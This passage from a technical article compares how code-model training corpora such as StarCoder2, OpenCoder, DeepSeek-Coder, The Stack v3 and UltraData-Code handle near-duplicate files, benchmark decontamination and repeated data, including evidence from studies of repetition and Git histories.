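Without whitespace, this becomes "#founduntilgivenmoment#inthesequence." The second "#" interrupts the sentence, so the docstring no longer matches, although every word is the same. If the student also renames the variable running_max to best, the solution doesn't match either. Neither version of the search removes the file, so a model can still learn the answer from it. Rewording the description would have the same effect.

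An unchanged copy of a benchmark problem can also remain in the training data if it is in a source that the team did not check. StarCoder2's documentation data includes programming blogs, tutorials and more than 3,500 free textbooks, any of which might contain a benchmark problem. Research papers on code models sometimes contain them too. The four unchecked sources total about 44 billion tokens, or 5% of the largest model's data. The small maths and coding datasets also include the official training problems from APPS and GSM8K. Using these is legitimate because they are separate from the test problems, but it gives the model practice with the same kind of question.

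A missed file can influence a model more than its size suggests. The largest StarCoder2 model made about 4.5 passes over its data, so it trained on each surviving copy four or five times.

### What the scores can show

The table gives the scores that Li and colleagues published for StarCoder and some of its competitors, as percentages of problems solved at pass@1.

| Model | Parameters | HumanEval | MBPP |
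|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 18.0 | 35.0 |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16 billion | 29.3 | 35.3 |
| StarCoderBase | 15.5 billion | 30.4 | 49.0 |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 33.6 | 52.7 |
| code-cushman-001 (OpenAI) | 12 billion | 33.5 | 45.9 |

The team decontaminated the training data, so exact copies of the test problems are unlikely to explain StarCoder's scores, although altered copies could still have raised them.

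It is impossible to tell from the scores how much near-deduplication helped, because the team did not train a StarCoder model without it. The controlled comparison in *The Stack* used models with only 350 million parameters. Its result may also hold for StarCoder, which is more than 40 times larger, but this is untested.

Comparing StarCoderBase with CodeGen-Mono doesn't isolate the effect of near-deduplication. The models are similar in size, and CodeGen's developers removed only exact duplicates, but CodeGen-Mono had extra training on a private set of Python code, and the models' other data also differed. StarCoderBase scored 1 point higher on HumanEval and 14 points higher on MBPP. SantaCoder and StarCoderBase used the same near-deduplication settings, so the large gap between their scores must come mostly from other differences, such as size and amount of training.

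StarCoder2 has the same limitation. Lozhkov and colleagues report that its 3-billion-parameter model matched or beat the much larger StarCoderBase. The new keep rule and wider near-deduplication might have contributed, but the model also had a larger dataset, a revised architecture and three times as much training. The team could not explain why the 7-billion-parameter model did worse for its size than the smaller and larger versions, though all three came from nearly the same pipeline.

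### Beam: checking matches by edit distance

Beam, an open model that the company Reflection released in 2026, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The Reflection Team first removed exact duplicates among the code files by comparing their Git hashes, keeping the copy from the repository with more stars and forks. It then used one process to remove near-duplicates from code, web pages and all other sources, both within each source and between sources.

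Like StarCoder2's developers, the Reflection Team used MinHash and LSH to find likely near-duplicates. StarCoder2's developers accepted the matches without a further check, while the Reflection Team usually compared each pair by edit distance in tokens, much as Lee and colleagues had done with English text.

Edit distance depends on token order across the whole file, while shingles preserve order only over a few tokens. Swapping the two halves of a file of 400 distinct tokens changes only four of its 396 five-token shingles, the ones that cross the middle. The Jaccard similarity between the two versions is 392/400, or 0.98, so StarCoder2's pipeline would almost certainly treat them as duplicates. But turning one into the other takes about 400 edits, so Beam's check would keep both, even though one is a real copy. The benefit of the extra check is that it also rejects MinHash's mistaken matches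 between unrelated files.

If a pair passed the edit-distance check, the Reflection Team removed the lower-ranked document. It ranked documents by source priority and document quality, with fixed rules for ties. For very long documents and highly repetitive groups, the team sometimes skipped the check to save time and relied on the ranking alone, accepting that this would delete some files that were not duplicates.

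After removing copies, the team still trained Beam on the code for an average of 2.3 passes. Near-deduplication let the developers choose how often to repeat the code, instead of leaving that to how often people had copied it on GitHub.

Decontamination was again a separate step, but a partial match was now enough to remove a document. The Reflection Team split each test problem into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and removed any training document that contained at least 30% of a problem's runs. The length of the training document doesn't affect this percentage, so a short problem inside a long file still counts as a full match.

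This method can still find a copy after some editing. A problem with 60 tokens has 48 such runs, and changing one token in the middle alters 13 of them. The copy still contains 73% of the runs, so the search finds it, whereas StarCoder2's search would miss a docstring with one changed word. After two changes that are far enough apart, 46% of the runs remain. After three, 19% remain, and the copy stays in the training data.

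## DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder: comparing whole repositories or single files

StarCoder2's developers trained on whole repositories but looked for near-duplicates among single files. In 2024, the developers of two other open code models disagreed about whether to compare repositories or files. The Chinese company DeepSeek compared whole repositories when it built DeepSeek-Coder, a family of models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters. OpenCoder's developers, whose models have 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, tried both methods on the same Python code and got better results from comparing files.

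### Why DeepSeek compared repositories

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder*, wanted the model to learn how the files in a project depend on one another. After filtering GitHub code with rules like StarCoder's, they processed each repository in four steps:

1. They searched the files for statements such as "import" in Python and "include" in C, which show when one file uses another.
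2. They put each file after the files it depends on, as far as possible. (Some files import each other, so no perfect order exists.)
3. They joined the files into one long text, with a comment giving each file's path.
4. They ran near-deduplication on these long texts, treating each repository as a single document.

DeepSeek-Coder compares whole repositories because comparing single files may remove some of a repository's files and disrupt its structure. The paper does not report a similarity threshold, the amount of code removed, or any model trained on file-deduplicated data to test whether the missing files do harm.

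### Two projects that share a library

Suppose a weather app and a budget app each contain the same 40-file charting library, in a folder called "charts". The library has 8,000 shingles, and each app has 4,000 shingles of its own code. One file in the budget app begins like this:

```python
from charts.axes import draw_axes
```

If the program compares repositories, the two apps have a Jaccard similarity of 8,000/16,000, or 0.5. This is below a threshold of 0.7, so both apps stay complete and every import works, but the corpus contains the library twice. If 500 apps had copied the library, the corpus would contain 500 copies.

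If the program compares files, it finds 40 pairs of identical library files and keeps one of each pair. If it keeps the copy from the repository with more stars, the more popular weather app keeps the whole library. The budget app keeps its own code but loses the "charts" folder, so the import above points to a missing file.

Deduplicating whole repositories can also delete original code. If each app had only 500 shingles of its own, the similarity would be 8,000/9,000, or 0.89, and the program would remove one app entirely, including its own 500 shingles.

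| | 4,000 shingles of own code per app | 500 shingles of own code per app |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing repositories | both apps stay, library kept twice, no broken imports | one app disappears, including its own code |
| Comparing files | all own code stays, library kept once, budget app's imports break | all own code stays, library kept once, budget app's imports break |

A broken import matters only if the model is trained on a project's files together. If a developer trains on single files in random order, the definition of draw_axes is usually in a different training example anyway.

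### OpenCoder's comparison

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, ran both methods on the Python files they had collected for RefineCode, their training dataset.

| | Comparing files | Comparing repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 485.8 million files | 11.0 million repositories |
| After | 30.5 million files | 7.5 million repositories |
| Tokens left | 32.7 billion | 99.5 billion |
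| Share of all tokens | 2.4% | 7.5% |

Deduplicating whole repositories removed only a third of them but more than 90% of the tokens. The deleted repositories must have averaged about 350,000 tokens, while the remaining ones averaged about 13,000. Forks of large projects likely explain the difference.

The repository method left three times as many tokens as the file method, but most of the extra text was copies. About 52 billion of its 99.5 billion tokens were in files identical to another file. When Huang and colleagues compared all the files the repository method had kept with one another, they could remove about 68 billion tokens. That leaves some 31 billion, slightly less than the file method had kept. The shortfall may be original code that was removed along with its repository, as in the second version of the example.

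DeepSeek's data probably contained many copies too. Its finished dataset had 75 million Python files, more than twice as many as Huang and colleagues kept, although it covered an earlier period and had already gone through quality filters.

Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and plotted its HumanEval and MBPP scores during training. They describe the model trained on file-deduplicated data as much better on both benchmarks, but they did not publish a table of final scores.

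As in the experiment with The Stack, the copies may have harmed the model or only taken up training time. About two-thirds of the training on repository-deduplicated data goes to surplus copies, while the model trained on file-deduplicated data makes three times as many passes over its smaller dataset.

Benchmark overlap could also have contributed, since repeated passes over the data expose the model to any leaked answers more often. The paper describes decontaminating the data used in later fine-tuning, but doesn't describe this as a step in preparing RefineCode's source files.

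### How similar two files had to be

Huang and colleagues report unusual matching settings: five-token shingles and signatures of 2,048 values, split into 16 bands of 128 rows. With these settings, the curve given by the formula in the first section is steepest at a similarity of about 0.98. The program would flag only 2% of pairs with a similarity of 0.95, and almost none at 0.9.

The numbers of bands and rows may be swapped. With 128 bands of 16 rows, the steepest point would be at a similarity of 0.74, close to the threshold in SantaCoder. But near-deduplication removed only 6% of the file volume, compared with more than half in The Stack, which suggests the stricter setting of 16 bands of 128 rows.

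If the strict settings are correct, removing identical and almost identical files was enough to produce most of the reduction. If the team used the same settings to compare repositories, it would have matched little besides forks. DeepSeek may have used a looser threshold and removed more, so its method could have done better than the version in this test.

### Cutting the text into chunks

During training, a model reads text in pieces of fixed length, which may start or end in the middle of a file. Huang and colleagues therefore tested chunks as a third unit of comparison. They joined the Python data in random order, cut it into chunks of 4,096 tokens and looked for near-duplicates.

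| Deduplication of the Python data | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Chunks only | 324.7 billion |
| Repositories only | 99.5 billion |
| Repositories, then chunks | 72.4 billion |
| Files only | 32.74 billion |
| Files, then chunks | 32.70 billion |

Chunks are a poor unit because the cuts fall in different places in different copies. Two chunks that have only a 1,000-token file in common share about 1,000 of roughly 7,200 shingles, a similarity of 0.14. If the cuts in two copies of a very long file are 1,000 tokens apart, the overlapping chunks have a similarity of only about 0.6.

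After file-level deduplication, chunk-level deduplication removed only 0.1% of the tokens. A model trained on data deduplicated by repository and then by chunk did better than one trained on data deduplicated only by repository, but worse than one trained on data deduplicated by file.

Huang and colleagues attribute the success of file-level deduplication to how much data it removes. The three models do rank in order of how much data was removed, but this can't be the whole explanation, because when they repeated SantaCoder's test of filtering by GitHub stars, the smaller dataset again gave a worse model.

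### RefineCode

OpenCoder used file-level deduplication for RefineCode, a dataset of about 960 billion tokens in 607 programming and markup languages. Nearly 75% of the raw files were exact duplicates. From each group of exact or near-duplicates, OpenCoder kept the file from the repository with the most stars, with the latest commit time as a further criterion.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned faster from RefineCode than from the training version of The Stack v2, in runs of up to 600 billion tokens. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deduplication, because RefineCode was also filtered with more than 130 rules and included code-related web pages.

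### Does comparing files harm work on whole projects?

Huang and colleagues concluded that file-level deduplication suits GitHub data best. Their evidence supports this for models that learn mainly to write short functions. But HumanEval and MBPP problems don't require code from other files, so they can't measure any benefit from keeping repositories intact.

The models were also unlikely to benefit much from whole repositories, because OpenCoder's 1.5-billion-parameter model processes only 4,096 tokens at a time and an average repository has 13,000.

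DeepSeek ran a more relevant test with CrossCodeEval, a benchmark of completing code that depends on other files in the project. The projects date from March to June 2023, after DeepSeek had collected its training data, so they are unlikely to overlap with that data. Guo and colleagues compared their 6.7-billion-parameter model with a version trained only on single files. Scores are the percentage of completions that exactly match the original code.

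| Language | Trained on single files | Trained on repositories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 16.02 | 16.14 | 0.12 |
| Java | 16.64 | 17.72 | 1.08 |
| TypeScript | 13.23 | 14.03 | 0.80 |
| C# | 14.48 | 16.23 | 1.75 |

The gains are small, especially in Python, the language OpenCoder used. Both models also received snippets that a search program had selected from other files. These snippets raised the repository-trained model's scores by 4 to 11 points, far more than the change in training data did.

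The test may understate the value of repository training, because it limited the input to 2,048 tokens, with at most 512 for code from other files. It also does not isolate the effect of deduplication, because repository training also changed how the files were ordered and joined, and the paper does not specify how the team deduplicated the single-file model's data.

In *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, Sapronov and Glukhov (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenCoder model on another one billion tokens of repository data, extending its input from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. On Long Code Arena, a benchmark that includes completing code within a project, the resulting model performed about as well as models trained on far more repository data.

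Different ways of arranging the repositories gave similar results. Most of the gain came from adapting the model to a new setting for representing token positions, which it needs for longer inputs. Training on single files at the original length was also highly effective.

File-level deduplication did not prevent OpenCoder from learning to complete code in projects. The OpenCoder study can't show whether a model first trained on intact repositories would have done better. Testing that would require training long-context models on each of OpenCoder's two datasets and comparing them on tasks that span several files.

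### What later developers chose

Developers have not settled on one method, as Chopra (2026) notes in *Git History Is a Pangenome*. *UltraData-Code*, a 2026 paper on building code datasets, describes comparing single files within each file extension. But several teams now use single files for early training and whole repositories later, when the model can read longer inputs.

*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes training first on 5.2 trillion tokens at the file level, with inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, and then on about 300 billion tokens of longer code data arranged by repository, with inputs of up to 32,768 tokens.

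ByteDance applied the same division to deduplication. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes exact and near-deduplication at both the repository and file levels, which produced two versions of the GitHub data. The company used the file version for the main part of training, with inputs of 8,000 tokens, and added the repository version when it extended inputs to 32,000. This keeps copied libraries from taking up most of the training but still gives the model intact projects once it can read more of each one. ByteDance did not publish a comparison with training on either version alone.

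Repository-level data has become more prominent as models have come to accept longer inputs. The Qwen team used about 600 billion tokens of it for a model that reads up to 262,144 tokens. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) calls this data "more impactful than file-level datasets alone", but gives no scores alongside the claim.

The Qwen team also masked highly repetitive passages, such as file headers and configuration blocks. Masked text stays in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In principle, a developer could treat copied libraries the same way. The budget app would keep its "charts" folder, so draw_axes would still be available as context, but the model wouldn't be trained to reproduce the library again. Processing the copy would still take computing power.

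NVIDIA instead selects repositories whose files depend on one another. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) points out that many repositories are collections of scripts or exercises that never import one another, so removing one file doesn't break the others. For most languages, the team kept a repository only if at least 20% of its code files import another file in it. It also dropped repositories that lost most of their files in deduplication, to avoid training the model on projects that were mostly missing.

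NVIDIA's results don't settle the question either. Singhal and colleagues tested a model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that the model must resolve by editing a project's code. Training on an additional 100 billion tokens of repositories, code changes and other mostly natural data raised its score after fine-tuning from 59.7% to 60.5%. Adding recordings of AI agents at work raised the score to 63.5%. The team did not test the repositories separately or compare ways of deduplicating them.

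## The Stack v3 and UltraData-Code: how many copies to keep

Most developers of open code models keep only one file from each duplicate group. Two large corpora from 2026 handle copies differently. Hugging Face published The Stack v3 in two versions, one with a single file per group and one that keeps every near-duplicate. UltraData-Code, built by the Chinese company ModelBest with Tsinghua and Peking universities, keeps about half the files in each group.

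### The Stack v3

Hugging Face downloaded the current version of 224 million GitHub repositories, finishing in August 2025. It skipped forks with fewer than five stars, which avoided many copies before the search for duplicates began. The repositories contain 43.9 billion files, but Hugging Face stored no text for 28.3 billion of them, including images, files over 5 MB and files in a format its software could not recognise. That leaves about 15.6 billion files, and the corpus stores identical ones only once.

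| Version | Size | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 113.7 TB | all kept, with group labels |
| After near-deduplication | 99.3 TB | one file per group |
| Training set, after quality filters | 15.9 TB (about 4.9 trillion tokens) | one file per group |

Near-deduplication removed 13% of the volume, compared with 52% in The Stack v2. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the new method corrects the bug in v2. Leaving out most forks may explain some of the remaining difference.

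The matching uses five-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7, as in SantaCoder, but Hugging Face made two changes. One is that the program now compares files across all languages. In The Stack v2, two copies of a header file could both survive if the software had labelled one as C and the other as C++.

The program also checks each candidate pair against the similarity estimated from the signatures. Hugging Face describes the result as free of false positives, which is slightly too strong. With signatures of 256 values, a pair with a true similarity of 0.65 would still pass about one time in twenty. Chains of matches can also put two dissimilar files in the same group.

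For the training set, Hugging Face ranked the copies by stars, forks and licence, and broke ties by choosing the repository created first. This favours the original project, whereas StarCoder2 broke ties by latest commit, which favours newer versions.

The full corpus lets other developers keep a different set of copies. Each file has a group label, a date, a licence category, a mark if it appears to be vendored code, and a list of every repository that contains it. A developer could, for example, keep three files per group, or prefer the copy in a library's own repository to the one in a famous project that copied the library. But the repository counts understate how often people copied a file, because most forks are missing.

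Hugging Face keeps the most-starred copy but reports no test of this rule, so there is no evidence that this copy is a better choice than a random one.

### UltraData-Code

*UltraData-Code* also used only the latest version of each repository. Cleaning left 7.11 billion files. Removing 472 million JSON and XML files left 6.64 billion, and near-deduplication reduced these to 3.98 billion.

The program ranks the files in each group of near-duplicates by their repository's stars, then by the repository's creation date and the file's length. It keeps the top half, rounding up, so it keeps one file from a group of two, two from a group of three, and 250 from a group of 500. It also keeps every file that has no near-duplicates.

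This rule removes at most half of any group, so the number of files with a near-duplicate must be at least twice the number removed. Near-deduplication removed 2.66 billion files, so at least 5.3 billion, or 80% of the total, had a near-duplicate. In Python, it removed 480 million of 1.05 billion files, so at least 91% had one.

Most of those Python files must have been almost identical to another file, because the matching was strict. The program divides each signature into 17 bands of 15 values and links two Python files only if at least three bands match. By the banding formula, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 2% chance of being linked, and a pair with a similarity of 0.9 has a 71% chance.

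The paper describes no separate step for exact duplicates, so the program apparently kept half of the files in each group of identical files too. That would explain why the corpus still has 575 million Python files, compared with OpenCoder's 30.5 million.

Halving the number of copies does little to even out the corpus. A file with 500 copies was 500 times as common as a unique file before near-deduplication and is still 250 times as common afterwards.

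One reason to keep more than one copy is that near-duplicates can differ in useful ways, like the version of "average" in the first section that handles an empty list. Another is that widely copied code may be worth training on more often. But the team did not compare its rule with keeping one file per group or with keeping any other share. The best available evidence on whether extra copies help or harm comes from experiments on repeated data, most of which used ordinary text.

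### Repeating everything and repeating a small part

*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that, for a fixed amount of training, up to about four passes over a whole dataset are as effective as new data. Further passes bring smaller gains, and performance eventually stops improving.

Repeating a small part of the data many times can do much more damage. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that copies made up 10% of the training data and the other 90% had no repeats. A model with 800 million parameters then performed only as well as one half its size. The damage was especially severe in induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

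Suppose a developer can train on 1,000 files, counting repeats. They could use 250 files four times each, or 900 files once each and one more file 100 times. The second option has more than three times as many distinct files, but the two studies suggest it is more harmful.

In the first option, every file has equal weight, so the mix of code stays the same. In the second, a single file takes up a tenth of the training. Memorising that file can lower the model's training error considerably, but it doesn't help the model with other code.

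Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, tested how the damage depends on the number of repeats. They trained six models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, but the team varied the number of distinct documents within that 10%. It could consist of 1% of the data repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

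The damage was greatest at an intermediate count. For the smallest model, the worst case was a set of about 50,000 tokens repeated some 1,400 times. For the largest, it was 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. Error on new text rose by only 1% to 4% in the worst cases, but small improvements in this measure require a lot of training. The largest model did only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the computing power. (That conversion rests on a curve fitted to six training runs, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

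When documents are repeated only a few times, none has much influence. When they are repeated thousands of times, the set of repeated documents is so small that the model can memorise it using little of its capacity, and the copies mostly waste training time. At intermediate numbers of repeats, each document recurs often enough to push the model towards memorising it, and the set is large enough to take up a lot of capacity.

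Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression, a simpler method that fits a weighted sum of inputs to an outcome. They hid some of the inputs from the model, so part of each outcome looked like random error. Repeating an example r times multiplies its weight by r. Because every copy has the same error, the errors don't cancel, and their contribution to the variance grows by a factor of r², rather than the factor of r expected from independent examples. The peak therefore does not depend on anything specific to language models.

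Larger models had their worst results at fewer repeats. Extending the fitted trend to a one-billion-parameter model puts the worst results at about 50 repeats, although such a model is nearly three times the size of the largest one tested.

These results support keeping few copies of heavily duplicated files, but they do not give an exact limit for GitHub data. Chudnovsky and colleagues used exact copies and repeated each duplicated document the same number of times, whereas a code corpus has duplicate groups of many sizes, and its near-duplicates contain some new text. The harm also depends on how much of the training the copies take up, so 500 copies of a short licence file do less harm than 500 copies of a large library.

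### How many passes code can take

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared the two kinds of repetition more directly. In one run, half of the training tokens came from documents used twice. In another, a third came from documents used four times. Both runs had the same number of distinct tokens and extra repeats. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents made the model slightly worse, by 0.004 bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts each byte of new text. The difference is small, as one would expect when no document is used more than four times.

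They also found that code can be repeated fewer times than web text before the model gets worse. They trained models of seven sizes, each with 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter. The best number of passes over the data was about four for web pages and between 2.5 and 3.1 for GitHub code. After 12 passes, the models trained on web pages were still better than after one pass, while the models trained on code were worse than after one pass by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte.

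Chai and Xiong link this to how predictable a source is. Code uses a narrower range of tokens than prose, and in their tests heavy repetition did more harm with more predictable sources. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that the best number of repeats depends mainly on data type and model size.

A model with more training data per parameter can make more passes. For web text, Chai and Xiong estimate that repeated tokens are worth on average half as much as new ones after

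R = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the total number of training tokens, repeats included, and N is the number of parameters.

For the 2022 test of near-deduplication for The Stack, which trained models with 350 million parameters on 236 billion tokens, this formula gives an R of about 13. By the estimate in that section, the model trained on near-deduplicated, permissively licensed code made about ten passes, so its repeated tokens probably still had considerable value. The model trained on CodeParrot's data made about 25 passes, well past the halfway point, which supports the suggestion that too many passes contributed to its low scores.

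The estimate is rough, because these models had more than twice as many tokens per parameter as any model used to fit the formula, and the limit for code is probably lower. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay, which is commonly used and reduces the harm from repetition, and they measured prediction error instead of programming ability.

The Stack v3's training set has 4.9 trillion tokens, so many models will not finish one pass over it. Developers who delete extra copies are therefore unlikely to have to repeat the remaining data.

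### Duplication and memorisation

Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise its training data, as Lee and colleagues found with English text. Chai and Xiong provide indirect evidence that this applies to code. They measured how much better a model predicts text it has trained on than new text from the same source. Over 16 passes, this gap grew faster for more predictable sources, and GitHub code was the most predictable of the seven they tested.

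The gap is an imperfect measure of memorisation. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the data many times in a row, the gap almost disappeared, even though the model became much worse at predicting new text.

The keep rule can also affect benchmark scores through memorisation. Suppose 100 repositories contain the same file of HumanEval solutions. Keeping one file per group leaves one copy, while keeping half leaves 50, which gives the model many more chances to learn the answers. The UltraData-Code team removed benchmark text from every corpus in its experiments, starting with a search for exact 13-token matches.

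### Alternatives to deleting whole files

SoftDedup (He et al., 2024) keeps documents but lowers each one's weight according to how common its content is estimated to be, as described in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026).

Allamanis's similar weighting scheme for code would give ten versions of a function the same total weight as one unique function. All ten would stay in the data, including, for example, the only version that handles an empty list. A developer could apply the weights by sampling, so that the model processes about one of the ten versions per pass. The model could also process all ten and learn less from each, but the copies would still use computing power. The group labels in The Stack v3 would make either approach easy to try.

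Wang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, chose instead to delete repeated passages within documents. A programming tutorial, for example, may be original except for a copied code example and a site menu. Comparing whole pages would either miss the overlap or delete the entire tutorial. Their method has four steps:

1. It splits each page at the ends of paragraphs, lines and sentences, and joins short pieces until they have at least 32 characters. It leaves recognised code blocks whole.
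2. It hashes each passage and counts its copies across the corpus. In ordinary text, it first replaces numbers with placeholders. It compares code exactly, because a different number can change what a program does.
3. It sets the number of copies to keep, based on the number found and the length of the passage.
4. It deletes surplus passages only where they form a stretch of at least 100 characters, to avoid leaving small gaps in the text.

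When a very short passage has C copies, the third step keeps roughly C × 0.97^(C − 1) of them. The number kept rises until C reaches about 33, then falls towards one. The step keeps fewer copies of longer passages, and only one copy of those with 512 characters or more. Wang and colleagues had noticed that passages with few copies were often quotations or text shared between versions, while those with many were mostly menus, copyright notices and other templates.

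The table compares this rule, for a passage of 128 characters, with the rules for whole files in the two code corpora.

| Copies found | The Stack v3 training set | UltraData-Code | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 250 | 1 |

UltraData-Code's rule keeps the most copies from the largest groups of duplicates, whereas Wang and colleagues delete almost all the copies in those groups. The experiments on repeated data support deleting them more than keeping them.

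Wang and colleagues tested their method on 562 billion tokens of web pages containing code. It removed about 11% of the text. They then trained one 30-billion-parameter model on the original pages and another on the processed ones, for 295 billion tokens each.

| Benchmark | Original pages | Repeated passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 36.93 | 39.30 |
| HumanEval+ | 51.53 | 57.06 |
| LiveCodeBench | 12.99 | 14.72 |
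| FullStackBench | 35.29 | 37.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.18 | 58.53 |
| Average | 37.98 | 41.40 |

The average gain of 3.4 points includes ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On the four programming benchmarks alone, the average gain is 2.9 points.

Neither model finished a single pass over its data, so extra passes did not affect the comparison, as they did for The Stack and OpenCoder. If the deleted passages had been useless but harmless, the second model would have had about 12% more useful text. A gain of three points seems large for that, which suggests the copies did some harm. But the team trained only one model on each version, so chance may explain part of the difference.

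The team compared rules for how many copies to keep on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, but not on these pages. After removing near-duplicate documents, it tested its own rule against keeping one copy of every passage. The average score over eight benchmarks was 52.90 with the team's rule, 52.14 with one copy, and 51.89 with the original data. Keeping a few copies of less common passages may therefore help slightly, but the difference is less than a point, and a copied sentence on a web page is not much like a copied source file.

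### Deduplicated corpora and corpora selected for algorithms

The UltraData-Code team also trained models on several code corpora, including The Stack v3. Each run started with the same one-billion-parameter model, already trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 10 billion tokens from one corpus.

The team applied another filter to both The Stack v3 and its own corpus to select files that contain algorithms. For each programming language, a language model labelled 50,000 sample files by their main purpose, and the team searched the files for typical algorithmic code. The team used the results to train a small classifier that scored every file. The filter also excluded low-quality, generated or repetitive files. It kept 13% of UltraData-Code's Python files.

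The table gives the average pass@1 on EvalPlus, which consists of HumanEval, MBPP and versions of both with additional tests. All four runs used only Python data.

| Source | Files kept per group | Before selecting for algorithms | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v3 training set | one | 29.0 | 41.9 |
| UltraData-Code | about half | 25.2 | 43.1 |

Selecting for algorithmic content made far more difference than the choice of corpus, raising the score by 13 points for The Stack v3 and 18 for UltraData-Code. Filtering UltraData-Code by quality alone gave a score of 24.0, slightly below the unfiltered data, while selecting by algorithmic content alone gave 37.1. Some of the gain may come from the choice of tests, because HumanEval and MBPP consist mostly of small algorithmic problems.

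The advantage grew with more training. In runs with 11 programming languages and 100 billion tokens, models trained on UltraData-Code scored 27.0 before file selection and 47.0 after it. Replacing half of the selected files with programming exercises that a language model had written from them raised the score to 57.1.

The first column of scores is not a reliable way to compare the two keep rules. The Stack v3 is 3.8 points ahead in that column, but UltraData-Code is 1.3 points ahead after selection, even though the team had not changed either keep rule. The corpora also differ in their cleaning rules, matching settings and treatment of forks and licences, any of which could affect the scores.

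Two corpora with the same keep rule can differ more in score than two with different rules. In the runs with several languages, The Stack v2 scored 17.8 and RefineCode scored 25.2, although both keep one file per group. The Stack v3 and UltraData-Code, which have different rules, scored 25.4 and 23.6.

The short training runs also leave out much of the repetition. If the selected Python files are average length, UltraData-Code has about 800 billion tokens of Python before selection, and a run uses just over 1% of them. A file with 250 remaining copies would appear about three times in the sample. In a full pass, the model would train on all 250 copies, which is in the range where repetition was most harmful in the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues.

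The Stack v3's group labels would allow a fairer test. Researchers could build three versions of the corpus, keeping either one file per group, half of each group, or every file, and apply the same filters to each version. They would then need to train a model on each version long enough for the copies to recur.

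## Git histories: many versions of the same file

Most of the corpora described so far are snapshot corpora, which hold one version of each repository, usually the latest. Git also stores the earlier versions, and some newer training sets use them. These history corpora hold many past versions of each file, or the changes between them.

A snapshot shows only the finished code, while much of a programmer's work is changing existing code. A commit with the message "Fix crash on empty list" closely resembles an instruction and its result. *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu et al., 2023) collected 57.7 million commits in a dataset called CommitPack, part of which went into StarCoder's training data. In the paper's tests, StarCoder repaired Python functions with a planted bug 8.7% of the time when given an ordinary instruction and 32.7% of the time when the prompt was laid out like a commit.

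According to Chopra, ByteDance used about 100 billion tokens of commit data for its Seed-Coder models. *Seed-Coder* reports 6 trillion training tokens in total.

### Full files and edits

Suppose a file has 20 versions, and each differs from the one before by a few lines. Every version has its own hash, so exact matching removes none of them.

A full-file history corpus treats each version of a file as a training document, so for a file with 20 versions, the model learns to predict nearly the same text 20 times. An edit corpus trains the model on the 19 changes instead. CommitPack can serve as either, because it stores the whole file before and after each commit. Those files average about 3,270 words both before and after the change. CommitPack takes up nearly 4 TB, although it covers only about a tenth as many repositories as The Stack v1.2, stops in 2016 and leaves out commits that change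 more than one file.

Commit datasets are usually checked for repeated changes rather than repeated files. Chopra's examples are CommitChronicle, which drops commits whose message or change has already occurred, and CommitBench, which drops identical changes. All 19 changes in our example are different, so both methods would keep them all.

Near-deduplication would be a mistake in an edit corpus, because removing version 8 of a file for being too similar to version 7 would discard the change between them. Developers can instead cut most of the unchanged text, as StarCoder's did, or mask it, as the Qwen team did with repetitive passages.

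### How much a history repeats

Chopra, who works at the software company GitLab, measured this repetition in three sets of repositories:

- a random sample of 306 public repositories in eight languages, each with a permissive licence, at least 10 stars and at least 200 commits
- 25 mature repositories, chosen by hand, with about 614,000 commits between them
- the 12 Python repositories behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes, which are also among the 25

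For each repository, Chopra added up the sizes of all distinct versions of every file and divided the total by the size of the current code. The median ratio was 19 in the random sample and 89 in the mature set. Excluding files that developers had since deleted, the medians were 13 and 53.

Git histories are repetitive because most commits change very little. Chopra compared the files in each commit with the repository as it was just before that commit, and counted text as old if it belonged to a matching run of at least 64 bytes, roughly one line. Only 8.7% of the text in changed files was new in the typical repository, and 1.9% in the typical mature one.

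These totals are an upper limit because published datasets include only part of each history. In the mature set, commits that change a single file, the kind in CommitPack, contain 17.5 times as much code as the current files, or 35 times as much if the dataset stores both the old and new versions. Small repositories probably contain less repetition too, since the multiple rose with the number of commits and the sample excludes repositories with fewer than 200 commits.

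### Near-deduplication across versions

Developers normally run near-deduplication on snapshots, where it compares files from different repositories. Chopra instead ran BigCode's published script on every version of every file within a repository. The script uses the same five-token shingles as SantaCoder and keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates. The table gives medians, with sizes given as multiples of the current code's size.

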